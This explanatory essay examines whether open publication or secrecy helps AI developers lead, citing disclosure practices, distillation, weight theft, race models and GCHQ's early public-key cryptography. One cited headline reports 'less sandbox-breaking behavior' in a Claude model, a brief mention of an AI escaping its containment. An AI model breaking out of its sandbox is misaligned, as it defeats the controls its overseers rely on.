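# How open publication and secret research affect who leads in AI

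## What a lead in AI is and how research becomes known

Universities and some companies publish their artificial intelligence (AI) methods, and some companies let anyone download their models. Other companies keep their results for their own use (proprietary research), and states keep some results secret by law (classified research). Companies deciding what to publish, and governments deciding what to fund or restrict, have to guess whether secretive developers can get ahead of open ones and stay ahead.

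Most of the argument concerns large models like those behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text, images and other data. Building one takes data, computing power and a method, and a developer can keep any of these to itself. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China.

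### Counting a lead

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A developer's lead over another is the number of months by which it reaches a given capability first. The same interval is the other developer's lag. These definitions do not specify which dates to compare when measuring that interval.

Suppose firm A finds a better training method in January. Its engineers are using a model built on it by April, and the firm releases that model in December. Firm B finds the same method in July, has its own model in internal use in September and releases it the following January. A leads by six months in discovery, five months in internal use and one month in release. If B had released its model in November, it would have led A by a month in release while still trailing by five months in internal use. Customers and journalists see little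 besides release dates, so a published estimate of a lag is nearly always an estimate of the gap between releases.

Something like this happens in practice with internal models, which developers use but have not released. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the new model had already helped its engineers with software migrations they could not otherwise have done. By then Anthropic also had a newer internal model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and that this estimate was for the newer model rather than the released one. He considers the two reasonably close in capability. He adds that METR had tested an early version of the released model that was better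 at AI research than the version customers got.

The date when a company first had a model can be hard to fix, because the model may keep changing until shortly before release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August as the latest date of training data collection. Any version the company's staff had in July was therefore not exactly the one it sold.

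Internal use matters most if the model speeds up research, because the developer can then spend the months before release building its next model with better tools than anyone outside has. If the developer is only safety-testing a product during those months, it gains much less from them.

### What a developer can disclose

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness as several things that a developer can increase or decrease separately. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. A rival who learns another developer's plans knows where to look, but needs technical information to build anything. Some pieces of technical information are much more valuable than others.

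The least a developer can reveal is that something works. A product launch or a published test score shows this without describing the method. Rivals then know the goal is achievable and can fund their own search for a method with less fear that it will fail. Bostrom notes that this knowledge alone is worth money, because whoever first learns that an important technology has become feasible can profit by trading on it.

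Open publication, strictly defined, means making a method public in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, with or without code. Many papers share the idea behind a method but fall short of this. Krakovna explains that a neural network's results depend on settings that researchers tune by trial and error, and on the computers they use, so a team with only the paper may fail to get the same result. Releasing the code removes much of the guesswork. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) counts a company's test of its model as reproducible only if the company has released both the code and the prompts. It cites research in which seemingly minor details of implementation changed the results considerably.

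When a lab releases a model's weights, anyone, including a rival, can download the model, run it, study its structure and train it further. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator, carries a report that the software company Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by starting from open weights released by Moonshot AI. Cognition did not have to pay for the original training. But weights alone are of limited help in making the next model, because the developer can keep the data and training method secret.

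Data and training details supply what is missing. A competitor with the data, the code and enough computing power could repeat the training. Partial details help it to budget. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which developers train models) at its Stargate site in Texas. From that figure, a rival can learn roughly how large an installation it is competing with, but it cannot work out the total computation without knowing how long the training ran, and it learns nothing about the method.

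Customers of a closed model get access only to its outputs. They send questions through the developer's service and keep the answers. This is the least useful form of disclosure to a rival who wants to understand the method, but it can be more useful than a paper to one who only wants to match the model's behaviour.

### How undisclosed work gets out

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's skill without anyone learning how the stronger one acquired it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls this illicit when others do it with the outputs of its Claude models. Training on machine-written text is otherwise ordinary. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that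 produced synthetic data for Astra, along with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models.

Rivals can also study a product for clues. Its speed and price suggest the model's size, and some services show the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They can also use the model to help engineer their own systems. Anthropic tried to block this in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company said it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, for example on training infrastructure or chip design. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Two days after the passage was published, Anthropic added a changelog entry to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which described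 the passage as covering the initial version of those safeguards.

Outsiders cannot collect a model's answers until it is released, but knowledge can leak earlier, when people change jobs. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. A researcher who moves brings knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which promising experiments failed.

Someone can also steal a model's weights before its release. The thief then has what an open-weight release would have made public, and has good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders can hardly count the cases. Developers take precautions against theft. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints (the copies of the weights saved during training) and tightened access to them after concluding that the model might reach the most dangerous level of hacking skill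 on OpenAI's own scale.

Research can also become known through independent rediscovery, which security measures cannot prevent. Laboratories that start from the same public papers and look for the same improvements will sometimes find the same thing. Bostrom counts this duplication of effort among the disadvantages of secrecy. Rediscovery requires no informant and may leave no trace, so a developer who sees a rival catch up often cannot tell whether its secret leaked or the rival made the same discovery independently.

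### Spillover and absorptive capacity

When research benefits people who did not pay for it, economists call this a spillover. Ideas spill over easily because they are non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of an algorithm does not leave less of it for others. But how much a follower gains depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use what others have found. A follower builds this capacity by doing research itself.

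A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let a developer's usable findings be

*K = O + a × s × R*

where *O* is what it has found itself, *R* what its rivals have found, *s* the share of the rivals' findings that gets out, and *a* the share of that which it can put to use. Take invented numbers. The rivals have 100 findings and half of them get out. A strong laboratory with *a* at 0.8 gains 40 findings, and a newcomer with *a* at 0.1 gains 5. If the rivals now turn secretive and *s* drops to a quarter, the strong laboratory loses 20 findings and the newcomer 2.5. Secrecy, on this simple account, takes most from the competitors who were closest behind. They are also the likeliest to rediscover what it hides, which the formula leaves out.

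*O* and *a* are also not independent. A firm that stops doing its own research and relies on other people's will gradually lose the ability to follow that work. Bostrom, drawing on the economists Cohen and Levinthal, gives this as one reason firms do original research even when they cannot keep the results to themselves.

Even reading the public record takes skill. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent and human experts search the published documents of six companies in parallel. For each company, the agent on average found more than the experts on 13 of 100 items and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and identifying these often took deep knowledge of the field.

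The formula also leaves out copying time, the interval between a result becoming known and a rival having a working equivalent. Copying time is never zero, so, as Bostrom argues, the originator of an idea may have an effective monopoly for a while even after explaining the idea to everyone. Some lead would therefore exist even in a completely open field, though secrecy can lengthen it.

### Who discloses what in late 2026

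When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with code. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017. Two years later, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Systematic scoring of companies' openness began only in 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and other universities give companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. It fell partly because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter, and partly because fewer companies cooperated. Part of the fall also reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs,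 an Israeli company, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The 34 items on what goes into a model (data, computing power, training methods and cost) matter most to a rival. The 13 companies in the latest edition averaged 9 points on these items, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each got 3 at most. The only item that a clear majority satisfied was naming the company that supplied their computing power. These scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, now several generations behind, but the developers' own documents from 2026 show little sign of a change.

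OpenAI describes Astra's data and training in two short paragraphs of its system card, disclosing that the datasets were diverse and filtered and that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). European law requires it to disclose slightly more. On the EU's standard form, OpenAI ticked the top box for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a fragment of one), which has no upper limit. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a well-known archive of web pages. A single press report describes a surprising exception. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published internal training curves in November and urged other companies to adopt a shared measure of how well their models predict data. If so, rivals can now see something of how OpenAI's models improve during training.

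Anthropic publishes at far greater length, but its reports also give rivals almost no information about how to make such a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all of them on tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. It describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material and includes a description of Anthropic's web crawler. According to thezvi, the equivalent section for version 5.2 has not meaningfully changed. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted organisations get direct access to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and a third outside group tested the 5.2 model before its release.

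The available evidence suggests that Google's position is similar. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google no points for disclosing basic information about its Gemini 2.5 model, such as size and architecture, and OpenAI also scored zero for basic model information. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the three Gemini 4 models that Google released that month as closed. Google DeepMind still publishes research, but it has placed an embargo on some of its papers.

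Developers that release a model's weights don't always explain how they made it. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, the model on which the latest index judged it, but its score still fell by 29 points, to about half its previous score. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, also for open-weight models. Among open-weight developers, only IBM, with a record 95, and AI21 Labs did well. Z.ai and Moonshot AI have also released weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the date and the skill tested. A company can also release the weights of some models but not others, as Alibaba did when it kept Qwen4-Max, which came out in November 2026, closed.

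There is much less to report about defence bodies. Wan and colleagues score only companies, so their index includes no ministries or military laboratories. Its closest item is whether a company names its five largest government contracts. A defence agency may pay for university research that appears in ordinary journals, then classify the system it builds with the results. Outsiders can then read the papers without learning whether the system exists, when it first worked, or when anyone began to use it.

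## The case for open research and the case for company secrecy

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting technology with military uses through industry and the scientific community. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, the National Academy of Sciences responded in September 1982 with a report on scientific communication and national security. Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel that wrote it.

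The Corson panel called the proposals for stricter controls "security through secrecy". In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes, it replied that "security by accomplishment may have more to offer as a general national strategy". The panel reasoned that a country's long-term security depends on its economic and scientific vitality, and that this vitality depends on vigorous research, which openness helps to sustain. On this view, a country that keeps making discoveries can remain secure even if its rivals read about earlier ones. President Reagan later cited the panel in a directive that seemed to leave fundamental research as unrestricted as possible, although Harold Relyea thought the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly.

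Corson's panel was advising a country, so its argument is hard to apply to a company. The United States loses nothing when a laboratory in California builds on a result from Massachusetts, but if the two laboratories belong to rival companies, the one that published has helped a competitor. Anyone who argues that publishing helps a company lead has to show what the company gets in return.

### How openness might put a developer ahead

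In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that academic and proprietary research differ mainly in how they reward scientists, and much less in what they study. Academics get credit for publishing first, and that credit brings jobs and grants, so they hurry to publish. A company scientist may run the same experiment but keep the results secret, because the employer profits from being the only one to know them. Under the academic system, results come out quickly and others can build on them.

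Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the idea to AI in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model startled American companies. He thought open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that people were wrong to conclude that China was overtaking the United States. DeepSeek had started from PyTorch (free software for training neural networks) and Meta's Llama models, added its own ideas and published them, so everyone else could use those too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet Waves six months earlier that a closed model protects its owner only for a while, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He put more trust in a team that keeps learning how to innovate.

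Openness also lets outsiders catch mistakes. One example comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argues for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor, but Leo Szilard talked him out of publishing. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got the measurement wrong and concluded that graphite was useless. With no published figure to check his against, the Germans pursued heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers the decisive wrong turn of their bomb project. He tells the story to show that secrecy works, but it worked because a published figure would have corrected Bothe's mistake, and a closed laboratory can make the same kind of mistake.

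Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* that knowledge spreads faster among AI companies in China than in the United States (Ng, 2025). American companies keep their methods secret, he wrote, and then spend huge sums hiring one another's key staff, who might know the "secret sauce", so knowledge spreads slowly and expensively. The faster spread in China is one reason Ng saw a path for China to pass the United States, although he thought the United States was still ahead. It is not clear how much of this speed comes from publication, because the Chinese companies he described also poach each other's employees and undercut each other's prices. Ng also called secrecy "a reasonable business strategy" for the American firms, so even if he is right about the countries, an individual American company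 may have no reason to share its methods.

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, makes a similar comparison. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he writes that many Chinese labs build on their peers' innovations, and that their close ties to universities let new standards settle and breakthroughs spread quickly. But while Ng describes Silicon Valley companies paying a fortune for secrets, Lambert describes engineers there going home and chatting about them with friends. If Lambert is right, American methods also spread at little expense, but only within these social circles.

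Lambert also describes a slower benefit of releasing weights, which is that a developer whose model becomes the standard gets a great deal of free research on its design. When Llama was the best open model, researchers in both countries ran their experiments on it, and what they learned was used in later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since taken Llama's place.

The Chinese record shows that openness quickly produces close followers. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some started building them only after DeepSeek's success. But catching up with other open developers is much easier than overtaking closed ones. Lambert is one of the keenest advocates of open models, yet he thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that they will keep trailing closed models. He suggests that an open model could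 win only if something fundamental changed, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a way to merge and share separately trained expert models.

### Reading everything and giving nothing

A closed company can read every paper that an open one publishes. The formula for a developer's usable findings, *K = O + a × s × R*, shows the advantage this gives it. If eleven equal developers each make 10 findings a year, publish them all, and can use 80% of what the others publish, each has 90 usable findings after a year, 10 of its own and 80 from the others. If one of them stops publishing, it still has 90, but the other ten have only 82 each because they can no longer read its work.

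The closed developer improves its position relative to the others by setting them back, though it knows no more than before. Every developer can reason the same way, and if they all close and nothing leaks, each has only the 10 findings it made itself. This free-rider problem explains how companies could abandon openness even though they all knew more under it.

In this example the advantage is small because each developer contributes only a small part of what the field knows. Suppose instead that one developer makes 100 findings a year and ten others make 10 each. If everyone publishes, the big developer has 180 findings and each of the others has 162. If only the big developer stops publishing, it still has 180, but each of the others falls to 82. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for a company that makes a large share of the field's discoveries.

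Advocates of secrecy believe that the leading labs are in that position. Aschenbrenner says that basically all progress in frontier algorithms now happens inside them and that "academia is surprisingly irrelevant". If so, a leading lab loses little by forgoing outsiders' help. Advocates of openness can reply that outsiders will look irrelevant in any field whose leaders hide their current methods. The arithmetic also assumes that a lab gains nothing by publishing its findings, which LeCun and Lambert deny.

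Followers save money as well as gaining knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* identifies the cost of research as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable. A follower that picks up methods from others avoids much of that cost and can spend the money on chips, or on its own ideas for overtaking the leader. But Epoch's examples of how methods spread are gossip, job changes and reconstruction from public information, and a company that stops publishing does not stop its staff from talking or leaving.

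The best-known description of a fast follower in this debate is a comment the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote on an article in November 2024, which the appendix to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* quotes in full. Gwern was relaying what Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster, had reported after meeting investors and researchers in China. On this account, Chinese science avoids daring leaps but is very good at following up once the target is clear. China could let the Americans spend fortunes, then "scoop up the results" and produce them more cheaply at scale, as the carmaker BYD did in competing with Tesla.

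Gwern was arguing against an arms race, and people who cite him in favour of company secrecy use only half of his argument. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an edited version of the comment, considers what a country would do after building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Its rivals would know that AGI was possible, would know more and more about how to build it, and could borrow, steal or imitate the first one. Gwern estimates the winner's lead at a year, or two at most. If rivals can catch up that quickly, secrecy may delay them, but not for long.

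Gwern's account of China is also open to challenge. A commenter on *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* called it a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the transcript, in which Hsu describes national plans to build data centres and produce the chips for them. Those plans seem less consistent with waiting for the Americans to finish. Gwern's comment also did not suggest that Chinese companies would publish what they learned from following the leaders, as DeepSeek did. In the forum debate *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a commenter recalls people's surprise that Chinese AI turned out to be open source and not a secret national project.

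### Secrets worth more than chips

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly three. A rival that didn't learn of these improvements would need about three times as much computing power as the leader after one year, ten times after two and a hundred times after four. He expects American labs to be years ahead in methods if they can keep them secret, so he thinks the secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times a rival's computing power. He guesses that American restrictions on chip exports raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so by his estimates a leak of one year's methods would cancel their effect.

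These multiples depend on the rival finding nothing on its own. Suppose the leader improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and a rival with no access to its secrets improves by 0.3. The gap then grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and takes five years to reach a factor of ten. If the rival also improves by 0.5, secrecy preserves the existing gap but doesn't widen it.

Aschenbrenner attributes the small leads of the past to open research. Until about 2022, everyone knew the basic recipe, and the quality of a company's model depended mostly on how much money it had raised for computing. Then the leading labs stopped publishing. They were also running short of training text, and the methods they were inventing to get around the shortage, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, would also be kept secret. He therefore expected "far more divergence" between labs, between countries,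 and between closed and open models within a couple of years.

Aschenbrenner believes that companies could keep such secrets if they tried, because only a few dozen people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough. He was told that quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give away their secrets in an hour's conversation. AI companies are more exposed than trading firms, however, because they sell their models' answers to the public and rivals can train on them. Aschenbrenner also thought AI companies' actual security was dreadful, with thousands of people having access to important secrets and researchers talking at parties. Part of the problem is that if precautions slow a lab's research by 10%, it falls behind less careful competitors, even if the country would be better off with every lab taking them. He thinks companies would need the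 government's help against determined foreign spies, which leads towards proposals for a state project.

His prediction of divergence has not held up well so far. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes it and replies that the gap appears, if anything, to be closing. In February 2026, Lambert found the gap holding steady at about six months, which surprised him because the top American labs could spend so much more. This counts strongly against the view that secrecy produces large and growing leads, but it does not show that secrets are worthless. Followers may have got them through leaks or distillation, or found the same methods themselves. Internal models may also be further ahead than released ones. Many developers of open-weight models keep their own methods secret too, so their success is only partly a success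 for open publication.

### A lead that feeds on itself

A stronger argument for secrecy is that a small lead might grow by itself when developers use AI in AI research. A developer whose internal model speeds up its research finds the next method and builds the next model sooner.

METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic. At that rate, a leader six months ahead of a follower that has no help from AI would do as much research in the next six months as the follower would do in 11.4. The follower would do six months' worth, so the lead would grow from 6 months to 11.4.

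That overstates the effect, because followers use AI too. They can buy access to the leader's previous model or another company's. If that makes their research 1.6 times as fast (an invented figure), the leader is only about 1.2 times as fast as they are, and its lead after six months is a little over 7 months. A leak or imitation that saved followers five weeks' work would cancel the growth. The lead compounds only if the leader's internal model is much better at research than any model its rivals can get, and they don't make up the difference by copying.

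A company that publishes nothing about its methods can still sell its rivals their best research tool, its model. To benefit fully from compounding, it would have to withhold the model too, or restrict what customers can do with it, as Anthropic tried to do in June 2026. Either step would reduce sales, and the company needs the revenue to pay for its next model.

A critic in the discussion of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that the extra intelligence would be worth so much. Cheap models can already do much of what expensive ones do, so competition reduces the value of having a slightly better model. The critic also thinks the evidence so far counts against secrecy, but grants that this could change quickly. These doubts are reasonable while people still direct most of the research, but they would be weaker if a model could do work that cheaper models couldn't do at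 any price.

Compounding also makes theft more dangerous to the leader. Aschenbrenner worries most that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. China could then run the same process, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been several years behind.

### Why companies publish at all

Companies have published some of their research, so secrecy must have disadvantages as well as advantages. Bostrom begins his analysis with the standard economic reason to expect secrecy, which is that basic ideas are public goods and a firm without some kind of monopoly cannot capture the value of the ones it originates. Economists who follow Joseph Schumpeter therefore regard monopoly profits as a reward for innovation. Requiring every AI developer to publish would spread existing methods faster, but it might reduce what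 companies spend on finding new ones.

According to Bostrom, a firm can still benefit from ideas it gives away. It has a head start while competitors copy them, and it builds absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. The firm may also own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads. In Bostrom's example, a mining company that finds a new way to reach difficult ore still profits from its own deposits after competitors copy the technique. Similarly, a company that rents out computing power can gain from a free model that gives more people a reason to rent. Publication also helps with recruitment, since researchers like to build a reputation, and lets managers compare their team's work with outside standards.

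When one company chooses to publish more than is good for its profits, other firms' incentives stay largely the same. Bostrom therefore thinks such a choice would more plausibly speed up the field than a rule imposed on everyone, particularly if the work is theoretical or improves a process. He notes an exception in a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, in which free innovation displaces so much proprietary innovation that growth slows. He calls the economic literature inconclusive.

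Bostrom expects openness to narrow the gaps between AI developers, regardless of how it affects the speed of the field. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. He also expects openness to change who leads. A small group can discover a crucial algorithm by luck, but is much less likely to obtain most of the world's computing power. Secrecy therefore gives a group that makes a lucky discovery a better chance of a long lead, while openness favours those who can afford the most chips.

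Bostrom adds a complication about size, with a toy model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building some AI system takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate *r* per year. A lone researcher has found a given idea after *y* years with probability

*p = 1 − e^(−ry)*

and has all of them with probability *p^k*. A group of *n* people who share everything with one another has found a given idea with probability

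*q = 1 − e^(−rny)*

and has all of them with probability *q^k*. The group is therefore *(q/p)^k* times as likely as the individual to succeed.

If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members, *p* is about 0.095 and *q* about 0.63. If the system needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the group has about a 25% chance of succeeding and the individual less than 0.1%, so the group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is between six and seven times as likely to succeed. Secrecy multiplies the advantage of being large, because a small team has to find every idea itself. A small company gains no such advantage by going silent while a large community keeps sharing.

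Publishing research while advanced AI is still far off need not prevent a company from leading later, because that research will have spread widely before the final stage anyway. Bostrom therefore considers a project that starts open, enjoys the benefits and closes when the race becomes serious. OpenAI's history looks much like this from outside, whatever the company's reasons were.

### A race in which developers choose whether to share

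In most formal models of an AI race, developers choose between careful and reckless development. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) instead let each developer choose whether to open its AI model or keep it closed. They believe theirs is the first AI race model to make this choice explicit.

Each developer *i* has a baseline position *dᵢ*, which is where its own work will take it. If it opens its model it gains *δᵢ* from the community, in the form of bug fixes, improvements and easier recruitment. Each rival *j* then gains *Δᵢⱼ* from seeing the model. Writing *aᵢ* = 1 for open and 0 for closed, developer *i* ends up at

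*μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ*

where the sum runs over its rivals. The race is winner-takes-all, so a developer tries to maximise its distance from its best competitor, *μᵢ − max μⱼ*, and does not care about its own position as such.

With the others' choices fixed, a developer therefore opens its research if it gains more from the community than its best competitor gains from the disclosure. Opening may change which competitor is best by helping a third developer leap ahead. The developers' choices are stable, in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, when no developer could do better by changing only its own decision.

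In a hypothetical example, three developers have 100, 90 and 60 points. A developer that publishes its research gains 5 points. It also gives 10 points to each developer behind it, because they have a lot to learn, and 2 points to each developer ahead. The leader keeps its research secret, since publishing would gain it 5 points and its nearest rival 10. The other two publish, since each gains 5 points and gives the leader only 2. The leader finishes with 104 points and the second developer with 97, so the lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. No developer then has a reason to change its choice.

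This fits Mladenovic and colleagues' point that a developer far behind has more reason to open, because its disclosure does little for the leaders. By that logic, a company may release its weights because it trails, and open models would then be open partly because they lag. The example also shows that the field's interest differs from the leader's, since the three positions would add up to 25 points more if the leader opened too.

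The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions that each developer knows exactly what everyone would gain, that each gain is independent of the others, and that developers choose only once. The model also assumes that a developer makes the same progress whether or not it can keep the profits, which rules out Schumpeter's worry that firms will innovate less if they can't. An extension lets developers open partially, for example by releasing weights alone, but the gains from doing so are still assumed. The model can show what follows if community help outweighs help to rivals, but it provides no evidence on whether that condition holds.

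The winner-takes-all assumption matters just as much. Ng rejects it and argues that AI will progress continuously, with no single finish line, and that a country benefits in proportion to its advantage. A developer that valued only its own position would choose openness whenever *δᵢ* was above zero, however much its rivals gained. Some apparent disagreements about openness are really about whether second place is worth having.

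### Where the two sides part

The rest of the disagreement is mostly about facts. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a closed lab jumps ahead and others identify its advances, reproduce them and close the gap. Aschenbrenner could accept the analysts' claim that "nothing stays secret forever," because a secret is useful if it lasts until its owner has the next one. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how long rivals take to copy a result compared with how often the leader produces a new one. It also depends on how much longer copying takes without a paper to read, since that extra time is all a company gains by not publishing.

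Open developers' short lag behind closed ones does not prove the case for openness. If open developers always match a closed company six months later, the closed company leads permanently. To support their argument, Liang and LeCun need examples of developers who overtook those who did not share their work, and who did so by sharing their own rather than by distilling closed models or buying more chips. Aschenbrenner needs an example of a method that rivals with comparable computing power wanted but failed to find for years.

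Even if rivals can copy quickly, two other factors could determine whether secrecy helps a company keep its lead. The first is how much better its internal models are at AI research than the models rivals can use. A large difference would let the lead grow faster than followers could reduce it. The second is how much the company loses in ideas and recruits by closing. It gives up little if it can still read everything others publish, hire whomever it likes and lose only outside bug fixes. It loses more if its best people leave for places where they can publish, because they take the secrets with them.

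## The case that a secret state programme can pull ahead

A government agency can keep secrets in ways that a company can't. It has no customers, so it never has to let rivals query its model, and the state can prosecute employees who leak. It can also read everything that universities and companies publish. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin argues that a secret AI programme inside an intelligence service would always outperform public knowledge, because it would absorb everyone else's advances, add its own and share nothing. He thinks the Chinese government and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, are the most likely to run such a programme. He puts the NSA's staff at about 40,000 and its budget at around $10 billion.

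The "always" is too strong. By the formula for usable findings, an agency that reads everything outsiders publish has *O + aR*, which is its own secret findings plus the share of theirs that it can use. The public has *R*, so the agency is ahead only if

*O > (1 − a)R*

If the agency can use 90% of what it reads and outsiders have 20 findings, it needs more than 2 of its own to be ahead. If outsiders have 1,000, it needs more than 100. Only an agency that understood everything immediately would be ahead automatically. Any real agency needs more secret research to stay ahead as the outside field grows.

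Cryptography is the best test of whether a secret state programme can pull ahead. Secret agencies worked on it for decades alongside an academic field that started from almost nothing, and some of the agencies' records are now public.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which was difficult for armies that needed vast numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked on the problem at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a phone line on which the recipient adds noise to drown out the caller and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the caller and recipient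 have agreed on nothing beforehand. Ellis realised that the method worked because the recipient took part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he wrote up a proof that the same could be done with ordinary messages.

He had no practical method, and his number theory was too weak to find one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it takes the original primes, and recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, later found a way for two people to create a shared secret key over a public channel. Both know a base *x* and a large modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *xᵃ*, the other picks *b* and sends *xᵇ*, and each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret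 number. Both now have *xᵃᵇ* (all modulo *q*), which an eavesdropper can't easily work out.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, suggested the general idea publicly in 1976 and published the same key exchange as Williamson that November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which Ellis describes as essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and a little under three and a half years ahead on the first working method. Williamson's paper on the key exchange predates the published one by only three months, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

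GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it began releasing its papers. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The US Department of Defense's profile of him, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, credits the three British researchers with making the discovery first.

This is a real lead in discovery, but Ellis declines to discuss any applications, so his account leaves open whether GCHQ was also years ahead in using the method. The secret researchers were not ahead everywhere, because Ellis admits that they had not anticipated the first public-key scheme based on the knapsack problem (choosing items that add up to a given total), which Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977. Schemes of this kind turned out to be weak, so GCHQ missed little of value.

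The other well-documented secret, differential cryptanalysis, lasted much longer. A modern cipher mixes a message with a secret key over many rounds, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can't trace a single message very far. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher adds the same key to both, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. Some differences survive from round to round more often than others, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

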